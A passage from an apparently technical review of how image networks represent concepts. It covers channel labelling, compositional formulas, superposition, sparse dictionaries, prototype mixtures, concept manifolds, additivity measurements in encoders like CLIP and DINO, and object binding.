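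The two results are compatible. Photographs form clusters, so the few most extreme images in almost any direction may resemble each other. Network Dissection is a stricter test, because a channel has to mark the area of one concept throughout the collection. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient (if the two regions are equally large, an overlap of 8% is enough), but the same threshold applied to the rotated features. So AlexNet's channels match single concepts better than random directions do. One plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel axes different from all other directions.

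Channels do better than a random rotation, but they may not be the best basis. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes searches for an image that strongly activates one channel in a late layer. Some searches produced the same hybrid of unrelated things, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, regardless of where they started.

### Logical formulas for channels

A channel that responds to several things may still follow a rule. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described channels with formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. Network Dissection had labelled one of them "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, including volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluding football fields, raised this to 0.17, so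 the channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

The average IoU across all channels rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since allowing longer formulas can't make the best fit worse. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

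A formula like "red AND square" does not by itself show that a channel is non-additive, meaning that it has a non-zero interaction, because the formula may come from the threshold above which we count the channel as active. Suppose a channel adds 1 for red and 1 for square. It gives 0 for the blue circle, 1 for the red circle, 1 for the blue square and 2 for the red square, which is additive. Its formula is "red AND square" if the threshold is 1.5 and "red OR square" if the threshold is 0.5.

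La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also object, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, that the formulas describe only a channel's highest activations. Their method finds separate formulas for several ranges of activation. The search may also miss the best formula, because it keeps only the ten best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports that an exhaustive search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

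*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) avoids the threshold. It scores a formula by the probability that the channel responds more strongly to a random image that fits the formula than to one that doesn't, and tests whether the score could be due to chance. The paper checks the method on output channels, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet-18, the method named the right class for 73% of these channels, compared with 19% for Network Dissection.

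Their method also shows how much the description depends on the researcher's settings. It produced two formulas for one ResNet-18 channel, and neither is the channel's definitive meaning. The best formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which scored 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. When the researchers required broader formulas, they got one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covered 1.6% and scored 0.82.

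### More concepts than dimensions

Why would a network combine a dog and a bathtub in one channel? Superposition offers an explanation: a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions overlap somewhat. The smallest example has three concepts in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The features are the sum of the directions of all active concepts. We read a concept by taking the dot product of its direction with the features.

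| Picture | Features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Concepts 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three concepts | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of a picture with concept 1 and one with concept 2 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

When one concept is active, its reading is 1 and the others read −0.5, which a ReLU would remove. When two are active, each reads only 0.5 because the other's overlap lowers it. A readout with a threshold of 0.75, which works well for single concepts, would miss both. When all three are active, the features are the same as for a picture with none of them.

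These features are exactly additive, so superposition is compatible with additivity. But superposition makes it impossible to read every combination of concepts correctly. Uselis and colleagues proved that this requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, and a network with fewer dimensions can succeed only if most combinations never occur.

Mixing features produces such combinations. A mixture of two photographs can contain the concepts of both, about twice as many as either photograph. In the last row of the table, the reading for each concept is 0.25. Averaging alone would lower it from 1 to 0.5, and the overlap halves it again.

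In a real layer, the overlap should matter much less. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical dot product of only about 0.02. If a photograph has 50 active concepts, each with strength 1, the overlap adds a random error of about 0.16 to each reading. The average of two such photographs with different concepts has 100 concepts with strength 0.5, and the error is about 0.11. The ratio of signal to error falls from about 6.5 to 4.5, so the concepts are still easy to read. An incoherent mixture is therefore a sign of superposition only if the layer is much more crowded than this or its directions are far from random.

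### Sparse dictionaries

If concepts are in superposition, the feature basis needs more elements than there are channels. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer has many more concept directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a few are active at once. Finding them is a problem of dictionary learning. One writes the feature vectors of many images as the rows of a matrix A and looks for

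A ≈ ZD.

Each row of the dictionary D is a direction, and the codes Z specify how much of each direction every feature vector contains.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that several older methods solve the same problem under different constraints. K-means clustering uses one dictionary element per vector, principal component analysis (PCA) requires orthogonal directions, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D. The newest method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), computes the codes with a small network, z = ReLU(xW + b). Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² while limiting the number of active elements.

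An SAE with 2,000 elements explained about 90% of the variance in features from the encoder DINOv2, compared with 55% and 67% for two variants of NMF. But its dictionary changed from run to run. When Fel and colleagues trained it four times with different random seeds and matched elements across runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was only 0.54. They interpret this to mean that roughly half the concepts recur and half are new. The same average would also result if every element had only a loosely similar partner.

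Their remedy is to make each element a weighted average of real feature vectors, with a small deviation allowed. This raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and hardly affected the reconstruction. But stable elements aren't necessarily the right ones. In the published pseudocode, the initial weights make each element equal to one of a fixed set of cluster centres. Runs that share these centres begin with the same dictionary, which may account for some of the stability.

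Fel and colleagues also tested supervised classifiers by looking for the dictionary element closest to each class's readout weights. With the largest dictionaries, the average alignment rose from 0.31 for the standard SAE to 0.62 for the constrained one on ResNet-50, and from 0.17 to 0.56 on ConvNeXt. So the constrained elements are more closely related to the classifier's decisions, although a direction for a whole class isn't a part like a beak or a wheel.

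The other test comes closer to measuring compositionality. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries on the pooled features. They then checked whether each object had a dictionary element that was active exactly when the object was present. For ResNet-50, the accuracy was 82% with the standard SAE and 96% with the constrained one. If the four objects are always different, answering "absent" every time would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so only the 96% is impressive. It suggests that the pooled features of a collage keep its objects separable. But with at most 20 objects and 2,048 channels, the test doesn't require superposition.

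Using directions as a basis also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that this can fail in a nonlinear network, because scaling up the activations in one layer can switch channels in later layers on or off. This objection applies to edits in earlier layers, but not to ResNet-50's class scores, which depend linearly on the final features.

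A dictionary can also come from a network's weights instead of its activations. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of CLIP's attention layers into singular vectors and describes each as a sparse sum of text concepts. One vector's description combines "pink red", "red telephone" and similar phrases. The method needs no image collection, but it relies on CLIP's text network, and ordinary classifiers don't have one.

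### Can people recognise the elements?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared channels and dictionary elements in an experiment with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a channel or dictionary element, nine contrasting images, and two more images. Participants had to pick which of the two belonged with the strongly activating images, so guessing would be right half the time. The experiment tested 80 channels each from ResNet-50 and VGG16, and a matching dictionary element for each channel. Each participant judged either channels or dictionary elements.

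In the first experiment, participants could choose by category without recognising any pattern if, for example, all the strongly activating images showed fish and the contrasting ones showed dogs. The researchers therefore took the contrasting images from similar categories in the other two experiments, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Correct for channels | Correct for dictionary elements |
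|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In both networks, people found dictionary elements easier to recognise in deeper layers, while channels showed no significant trend with depth. ResNet-50's dictionary elements were easier to recognise than VGG16's, but the two networks were about equal for channels. ResNet-50's dictionary elements were also spread over more channels, which Colin and colleagues regard as a sign of greater superposition.

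This is good evidence that channels mix patterns that another basis can separate. It is weaker evidence for large dictionaries, because the researchers didn't learn one for a whole layer. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used NMF to find ten elements in the layer's activations for those images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. Elements can also be recognisable without being compositional. A dictionary with a separate element for each combination, such as "red square" and "blue square", would probably do very well in this test without representing colour and shape as parts.

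### Subspaces

Some concepts may need more than one direction. The indigo bunting edits of Neukirch and colleagues used a decomposition into subspaces by Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. The method collects feature vectors from the positions of many final feature maps and groups those that are sparse linear combinations of each other. The main directions of each group, found by PCA, span that concept's subspace. Since a feature vector φ is the sum of its components φ₁, φ₂, … and the remainder φ⊥, the class score splits in the same way, apart from a constant:

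w · φ = w · φ₁ + w · φ₂ + … + w · φ⊥.

Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds for any split of φ into parts that add up to φ, even random subspaces, because the readout is linear. So although they present completeness as a guarantee that the concepts reflect the model's actual reasoning, the choice of these particular subspaces needs other evidence.

One test erased concepts from photographs in order of relevance and filled the gaps with plausible content. ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster when the concepts were MCD's subspaces than when they were subspaces from simpler clustering. Versions that forced all concepts to be orthogonal found only one relevant concept per picture and didn't separate a golden retriever's head from its fur. The directions for parts that usually appear together may therefore not be orthogonal.

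Vielhaben and colleagues also argue that subspaces give shorter explanations. They needed an average of 4.8 subspaces to cover half of a class's readout weights (measured by squared length), compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. However, each subspace had about 44 dimensions, or roughly 212 in total, so the single directions are more economical when counted by dimension.

The split is unique only if the basis vectors of all the subspaces are linearly independent. The researchers assume that no two subspaces overlap, but this isn't enough in general. The three lines at 120° don't overlap either, yet d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so adding the same amount of each doesn't change the total. A unique split therefore rules out superposition. MCD avoids the problem by finding concepts for one class at a time. The ten classes in the study would together need about 2,120 dimensions, more than ResNet-50's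 2,048, so their subspaces can't all be independent. The "sky" subspace for one bird may partly coincide with the subspace of a quite different concept for another class.

### Mixtures of prototypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the linear representation hypothesis and came to doubt it. They learned a dictionary of 32,000 elements for DINOv2, whose vectors have only 768 channels. If the elements were packed as efficiently as possible, they would all be nearly orthogonal. Most were, but some formed tight clusters, and some formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, like the two ends of one scale. Elements for position were active almost everywhere, although under the hypothesis, each element should be active only rarely.

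The researchers propose instead that each token is a sum of mixtures. Each group of prototypes, such as animals, colours or textures, contributes a weighted average of its members:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is prototype j of group i. A token on a rabbit might combine 90% "rabbit" and 10% "cat" from the animal group with 70% "brown" and 30% "grey" from the colour group. The weights in a group add up to 1, so a token that is already 100% "rabbit" can't become more of a rabbit.

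Fel and colleagues prove that the output of an attention layer has the proposed form. The form arises because each attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, outputs a weighted average with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds these outputs. The proof doesn't cover the layer's input or the output of an ordinary nonlinear network, both of which a transformer also adds. It also doesn't apply to ResNet-50, which has no attention.

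The evidence is preliminary. About ten prototypes per image reconstructed the tokens as well as the large dictionary or better. In another test, straight lines between two tokens moved away from the other tokens, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. Fel and colleagues consider this consistent with their hypothesis, but the sums of such mixtures form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result therefore fits only if different tokens use different groups of prototypes, or if real tokens fill a small part of the region the hypothesis allows. Paths through neighbouring tokens also stay close to real tokens more or less by construction.

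Even if the hypothesis is right, the final features alone aren't enough to recover the prototypes. A regular hexagon, for instance, can be made by adding every point in a triangle to every point in the same triangle turned upside down, or by adding the points of three line segments in the same way. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which parts produced it. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using signals from inside the network, such as the outputs of the separate attention heads.

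The researchers also found that, for many ImageNet classes, an important concept was active everywhere except on the object, but its activity vanished when they removed the object from the picture. An edit that seems to affect only the background could therefore remove information about the object.

### Curved surfaces

Concepts like hue, age or the time of day vary continuously, and their features may lie on a curve or curved surface (a manifold). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe features as a sum with one point from the surface of each active concept:

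x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

If hue lies on a circle, for example, its contribution is (cos θ, sin θ) in some plane, and changing the hue means changing the angle θ.

The evidence comes from artificial data and a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, not from an image classifier. In the language model, the days of the week formed a ring, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving the activations gradually from one day to the next changed the model's output smoothly.

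The SAEs spread each of these surfaces over many overlapping elements that each covered a small region, even though a circle needs only two coordinates. On the surface for years, some elements responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten. Such elements mean little individually, and strengthening one of them pushes the features off the surface.

Bhalla and colleagues think this could also explain why dictionaries differ from run to run, since many sets of elements can cover the same surface equally well. For example, with non-negative codes, the three directions at 120° can reach every point in the plane, and so can the same three turned by 60°. The best pairing of these two sets has an average cosine of 0.5, close to the 0.54 found for DINOv2. But the explanation works only for coarse coverings. With twelve directions spaced 30° apart, two sets could differ by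 at most 15°, so the best pairing would have an average cosine of at least 0.97.

Curved surfaces and prototype mixtures are both compatible with additive features, as long as each concept's contribution doesn't depend on the others. The views differ on whether the values of one concept lie along a line, between prototypes or on a curve. An additivity test on combinations of colour and shape can't distinguish them.

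### Inverted images that could tell the views apart

Edits within a single concept can distinguish the views, because each view allows different feature vectors. The table compares three of these views. A subspace alone yields no prediction about such edits, because it doesn't specify which of its points correspond to real pictures.

| Edit | Independent directions | Mixtures of prototypes | Curved surfaces |
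|---|---|---|---|
| Scale one element up | The concept keeps getting stronger | The change stops at the prototype, and beyond it no natural image fits | The features soon leave the surface |
| Average the vectors for red and green | Red and green, each at half strength | A normal intermediate colour | A point off the surface, perhaps a greyish colour |
| Move along a curve from hue to hue | No advantage over a straight line | No advantage over a straight line | A real colour at every step |

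Neukirch and colleagues ran the closest test of scaling, and had less success strengthening concepts than weakening them. A maximum concept strength would explain this, but so would FeatInv's limited training range. The search method of Shirahama and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations if it were used to check whether matches suddenly disappear as a concept is strengthened in small steps. Fel and colleagues mention that strengthening SAE elements often stops having an effect beyond some point, but they have not tested their prediction with inverted images.

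Experiments on averaging have used whole photographs, which differ in many concepts at once, so the results show little about how the values of one concept are arranged. The tests of straight and indirect paths in DINOv2 compared only feature vectors and produced no images.

Krey and colleagues applied a series of 10-degree hue shifts, which is the nearest thing to moving along a curve. If hue lies on a circle in feature space, each shift is a small rotation in one plane, which a linear map can perform. The sequences changed the hue for a while before they failed, but other arrangements of the colours would also allow this. Krey and colleagues didn't compare the sequence with a straight path between the same colours.

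Suppose red is at d₁ and green at d₂ in the plane of the earlier example. Their average is (0.25, 0.43). If colours are mixtures of red, green and blue prototypes, real yellow could lie at this average, and inverting it should produce a normal yellow. If hue lies on a circle of radius 1, real yellow is at (0.5, 0.87), twice as far from the centre, and the inverted average should look dull or greyish. Encoding pictures of the same object in red, yellow and green would show where yellow really is. The comparison has to include the lengths of the vectors, because within this plane the two candidates for yellow point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1.

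## Do direct measurements find additive structure?

We can also test additivity by encoding pictures, without a decoder or an image prior. The test needs a picture for every combination of several concepts, such as every colour with every shape at every position. As with the four coloured shapes, we average the features for each concept value, add up the resulting part vectors to predict each picture's features, and compute R². Every shape and position occurs equally often among the red pictures, so in an additive space, subtracting the overall average from the average of the red pictures cancels the shape and position contributions and leaves the part vector for "red".

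Trager and colleagues applied this averaging to CLIP, mostly to its text vectors. One test used MIT-States, a collection of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. The standard method compares each photograph with the text vectors of all 28,175 possible pairs, and got 7.7% of the pairs right. Using only 360 part vectors, averaged from those text vectors, raised this to 11.5%. On a second dataset, the part vectors did slightly worse than the full set (10.8% against 12.4%). So the additive approximation loses little accuracy for text. But the captions "red car" and "red house" share a word, which makes additivity less surprising in text than in pictures.

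### Projection and whitening

For image features, Uselis and colleagues (2026) add two steps. They first train a linear readout for every concept and project the features onto the span of the readout weights, which discards everything the readouts don't use. They do this because a large pretrained network may encode much besides the concepts being tested.

The projection can also hide departures from additivity. Suppose the four coloured shapes have additive features in two channels, and a third channel is active only for the red square:

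| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The widest-margin readouts for colour and shape use only the first two channels, so projection removes the third and raises R² from 0.91 to 1. This matters for inversion because a decoder receives all three channels. In the paper's datasets, the listed concepts determine nearly everything in the picture, so most of what the projection discards must also depend on those concepts.

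The second step, whitening, keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. After whitening, R² is the share of variance that an additive model explains in each remaining direction, averaged over those directions. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model explains all the variance in half the directions and none in the rest, or half the variance in every direction.

### Why perfect generalisation requires additivity

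Uselis and colleagues' theorem linking generalisation to additivity applies to a fixed encoder and k concepts with two values each. A linear readout for each concept is trained on some of the 2ᵏ combinations, using gradient descent and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The theorem covers two rules for choosing the training set. One allows any set with one more than half of all combinations. The other allows any single combination together with the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. For ten concepts, the training sets contain 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

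Readouts trained on any allowed training set must classify all combinations correctly (transferability), and their probabilities must be the same whichever set was used (stability). Uselis and colleagues also list divisibility, which means that for every combination, some point in feature space gets exactly those labels, but transferability already implies this. These conditions hold if and only if the features are additive and the steps for different concepts are at right angles.

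Moving the red square from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.2) in the additive version of the four shapes shows what stability adds. Readouts trained on any three of the pictures still classify the fourth correctly, but a colour readout trained without the red square gives that square an 80% probability of being red, while one trained without the red circle gives it 73%. (These figures use the proof's scaling, in which the closest points on either side of the boundary score +1 and −1.) So this small departure from additivity violates only stability, and accuracy remains perfect.

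The proof uses the fact that gradient descent with this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes, where a class includes all weighted averages of its pictures. In a training set made of one combination and its k neighbours, only one picture differs from the others in colour, so it must be the closest point on its side and score exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is the only one of its colour in some training set, and stability makes the readout the same in all of them. The colour readout therefore gives every red picture +1 and every blue picture −1, whatever else they show.

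The closest point on the other side must be the picture that is identical except for its colour. A mixture of circles and squares would get an intermediate score from the shape readout, and Uselis and colleagues rule this out by comparing two training sets centred on neighbouring combinations. The step between the two pictures is 2w/‖w‖², where w holds the weights of the colour readout. Since w never changes, the same step turns any blue picture red, so the structure is additive. Changing the shape does not change the colour score, so the shape step must be at a right angle to the colour step.

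The theorem doesn't determine how additive a network should be if it handles 90% of unseen combinations, or if its readouts agree only roughly. Uselis and colleagues suggest relaxing the stability assumption in future work. The proof also covers only two values per concept, while the datasets they measure have up to 68.

### How additive are CLIP, SigLIP and DINO?

They tested encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three grids of pictures.

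| Dataset | What varies | Pictures | Part vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | Colour, shape, size, orientation, two position axes | 180,000 | 49 |
| PUG-Animal (rendered animals) | Animal, background, size, texture | 39,168 | 138 |
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | Object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two position axes | 64,800 | 40 |

After projection and whitening, R² was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained encoders. For an untrained CLIP-type network, it was 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and lower than for the trained encoders on every dataset.

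The untrained network's score is surprisingly high, given that an additive model would explain less than 0.4% of the variance of random vectors on grids this large. The score is probably higher because the pictures themselves are partly additive. For instance, changing the background changes most pixels in the same way whichever animal is in front of it. This may also explain part of the trained encoders' scores, so their improvement over the untrained network is more informative than the scores alone.

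The variance that the additive model leaves unexplained doesn't necessarily mean the network has failed. A texture that is hard to see on a small animal should change the features less than it does on a large one, so the features can't be additive in size and texture. In PUG-Animal, the pictures that best fitted the additive model for SigLIP2 were generally clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to see.

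Uselis and colleagues also found that the additive model's errors were spread over many directions, and concluded that the unexplained variance has no particular structure. That conclusion is too strong. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so if the readouts span 40 dimensions and R² is 0.5, the errors must occupy at least 20 of them. Systematic interactions could also spread errors over many directions, since 68 animals and 64 backgrounds alone allow 4,221 independent interaction terms.

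### Are the part vectors at right angles?

The theorem predicts right angles between the steps of different concepts. To test this, the researchers computed the absolute cosine similarity between part vectors, after centring them within each concept. The similarity averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same concept. In the untrained network, the figure for different concepts was 0.32.

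The figure for different concepts is fairly good evidence. Random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the concepts aren't perfectly separate, but training clearly brings them closer to right angles. The figure within concepts is much weaker evidence, because centring partly determines it. A concept's centred vectors add up to zero, so two vectors must point in opposite directions, with an absolute cosine of 1. Three vectors of equal length must lie 120 degrees apart, which gives 0.5. Several concepts in these datasets have only two or three values.

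The part vectors also show how the values of one concept are arranged. In one CLIP model, the vectors for size and vertical position in dSprites lay almost on a line, while those for orientation formed a gentle curve in a plane. Additivity allows both arrangements. Concepts with unordered values, such as which animal is shown, needed more dimensions.

### From grids to less controlled pictures

For a less artificial test, Uselis and colleagues used ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures each captioned with an adjective and a noun. They kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which left 3,243 pictures and many missing combinations. These gaps would bias simple averages, so the researchers solved a system of linear equations to find the part vectors.

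The untrained network's R² was below 0.1, and all the pretrained models scored substantially higher. Scores for individual pictures varied widely. For SigLIP2, the best-fitting pictures generally scored above 0.75 and the worst below 0.10, and a few of the worst seemed to be mislabelled. The large difference in cosine similarity found on the grids nearly disappeared. For one CLIP model, the cosine similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. This would be expected if the difference on the grids came mainly from concepts with few values, because centring 80 vectors hardly constrains the angles between them.

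Stein and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast between rendered and natural pictures in CLIP. Vectors averaged from labelled pictures predicted combinations perfectly for the rendered solids. For photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, their average precision was 0.81, compared with 0.45 for random vectors.

They also developed a method that finds concept vectors without labels. It searches for a subspace in which the pictures form clear clusters, for example by colour, and takes the cluster centres as concepts. It then removes that subspace from the features and searches what remains for the next group, such as shapes. This forces concepts from different groups to be at right angles. For the rendered solids, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the labelled averages, while the best existing method reached 0.75. For the birds, the similarity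 fell to 0.77, and the vectors predicted combinations about as well as principal component analysis (0.65 against 0.66). Additive structure may be weaker in photographs, or the labels for a bird's colour and size may be less clear-cut than those for a rendered cube.

### Does additivity go with better generalisation?

Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10% of the combinations in each grid and tested them on unseen ones. Encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate. This held when the readouts were trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though the trend flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum.

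R² and accuracy may rise and fall together partly because both depend on the same readouts. If a concept is hard to decode, its readout weights will be noisy, the projection will keep the wrong directions, and R² may fall along with accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern when they used CLIP's text vectors as readouts, but those vectors determined both the accuracy and the projection. Better encoders may also simply do better on both measures. Projecting onto directions estimated from a separate set of pictures would make R² and accuracy less dependent on the same readouts.

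### Supervised classifiers

None of the encoders in these measurements is a supervised classifier. The best evidence about classifiers comes from an earlier paper by Uselis and colleagues. In 2025 they trained ResNet-50 from scratch to recognise two concepts at once, such as a digit and its colour. Each concept had n values. During training, each value appeared with only k of the other concept's n values. With n = 10 and k = 2, for example, the network saw 20 combinations and had to generalise to the other 80.

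The outcome depended on the share of combinations in the training data:

| Combinations seen | Concepts decodable? | Additivity | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% accuracy | Little | Chance level |
| 25–75% | Yes, about 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Yes, about 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The researchers tested decodability by training new readouts on all combinations. In the middle range, both concepts were therefore linearly readable from the features, but the network's own readouts often failed on new combinations. The R² of 0.8 isn't comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 for CLIP and the other encoders, because the researchers neither projected nor whitened the features here, and because these networks had only two concepts to learn.

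In the main experiment, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on seen ones, even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. But each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, nothing in the data shows which label refers to the colour. A similar experiment on MPI3D is more convincing, because each value appeared in two combinations and extra pictures still didn't help.

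Greater variety increased both additivity and accuracy, so the experiment can't show that one causes the other. It does show that supervised training can produce strongly additive features when the labels and data require them. A further test in the 2026 paper used no network or pictures. The researchers adjusted the feature vectors directly to suit readouts for several concepts, and R² was at least 0.7 in most settings. ImageNet training doesn't require additive features, because each picture has only one label.

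One of the pretrained networks in the 2025 paper is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50. The researchers estimated part vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the remaining combinations. This method classified the background in PUG-Animal with over 90% accuracy for every network, including the ResNet-50. Results for other concepts were mixed.

They also trained readouts on a set of deliberately difficult shapes, using 93% of the combinations, and tested them on the remainder:

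| Pretrained network | Linear readout | Nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised on ImageNet | 79% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 80% | 92% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 86% | 95% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 76% | 84% |

With a linear readout, the classifier did slightly better than CLIP and about as well as the DINO network with the same architecture. A nonlinear readout raised accuracy by 12 points for the DINO ResNet-50 but by only 3 for the classifier, which suggests that the classifier had lost some of the information rather than just storing it nonlinearly. However, low accuracy could mean that a concept is hard to decode even from familiar combinations. Neither paper reports R² for a classifier trained on ImageNet.

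### What a middling R² means for mixtures

With an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, adding part vectors gives features that are partly right. The typical cosine similarity between the predicted and true features, measured from the overall average in the projected and whitened space, is √R², or about 0.63 to 0.77, which is an angle of roughly 40 to 50 degrees. A generator that always produces natural-looking pictures could turn many of these predictions into pictures of the intended combination and some into pictures of something else, much as FeatInv did with averaged feature maps.

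But FeatInv's mixed results could occur whether ConvNeXt's features are partly additive, perfectly additive or not additive at all. The measurements also come from networks other than ConvNeXt and describe each picture with a single vector, whereas FeatInv mixed whole feature maps. A direct comparison would be to compute the additive model's error for each combination in ConvNeXt, then replace one part vector with another and invert the result. If non-additivity causes the mixed results, the edits should fail mainly for the combinations with the largest errors.

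## Do the features record which parts belong together?

The additivity measurements mostly used pictures of a single object, where any colour or texture must belong to that object. A scene with two objects raises the question of binding, which is whether the features record which colour goes with which shape or only which colours and shapes are present.

### How two scenes can get the same features

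The earlier calculation showed that pooled features lose the pairing if they are sums over both objects and properties. In the additive version of the coloured shapes, for example,

red square + blue circle = (1, 1) + (0, 0) = (1, 1),

blue square + red circle = (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1).

No readout or inversion method can tell these two scenes apart from their pooled features, however powerful it is.

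A network can record which properties belong together by keeping positions separate. Suppose one channel detects red and another detects squares. A feature map with one position per object holds (1, 1) and (0, 0) if one object is both red and square, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) if one object is red and the other is square. Pooling over positions loses this difference unless some channels combine a property with a place, such as "red on the left" and "square on the left".

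Pooling preserves features for conjunctions. If a third channel is active only for red squares, the scene with a red square and a blue circle has the pooled features (1, 1, 1), while the scene with a blue square and a red circle has (1, 1, 0). But each conjunction needs its own channel, so eight colours and eight shapes require 64 channels, and three concepts with 50 values each require 125,000. Multiplying colour by shape takes fewer channels. Suppose red and square count as +1, blue and circle count as −1, and one channel holds the product of an object's colour and shape. The products then add up to +2 for the first scene and −2 for the second.

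A network could also record which patches belong to the same object by including a shared tag in their vectors. Suppose each object covers two patches, one showing its colour and one its outline, and the tag is t₁ for one object and t₂ for the other. Plain pooling destroys this information too, because both scenes add up to u(red) + u(blue) + u(square) + u(circle) + 2t₁ + 2t₂.

### Classifying pictures without their arrangement

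A classifier may need little information about how parts are arranged to predict ImageNet labels. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 with many of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so each final feature vector depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. BagNet computes class scores for every patch and averages them, so the positions of the patches don't affect the final scores.

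With 33-pixel patches, BagNet ranked the right class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet at 80.5%. Its evidence for a class was sometimes odd. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence often came from fingers on a greenish background, because people hold up their catch for the photograph.

So predicting most ImageNet labels doesn't require a record of how distant parts fit together. Ordinary classifiers might still contain one, and BagNet could bind colour to local form, since a 33×33-pixel patch can show both.

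Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks on pictures scrambled by an algorithm that roughly preserves the local features but not their positions. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognise. The algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations and is known to fail for ResNets, so this result may not carry over to ResNet-50.

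In another test, they covered several separate patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches don't interact, the changes in the class score from covering each one add up to the change from covering them all. For VGG-16, the changes nearly added up when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) draws a stronger conclusion from comparisons with people. It reports that the networks encode local edges and some relations between them but don't appear to represent global shape at all. All of these results are about convolutional networks of the 2010s. They may not hold for ConvNeXt or SwinV2, since interaction increased with depth and accuracy.

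### What a second object does to the first

The airliner and coffee mug pictures showed that an object's features can depend on its neighbours. Wang and colleagues had already measured this effect in VGG with a similar sequence. An airplane stayed still while another object moved in from the left, 10 pixels per frame, until it hid the plane.

The score for "airliner" dropped sharply long before the second object came near the plane. The researchers measured the scores before softmax, so softmax can't explain the drop. In the last convolutional layer, the activations at the plane's positions also changed while the objects were still apart, by about as much as when the second object covered the plane completely.

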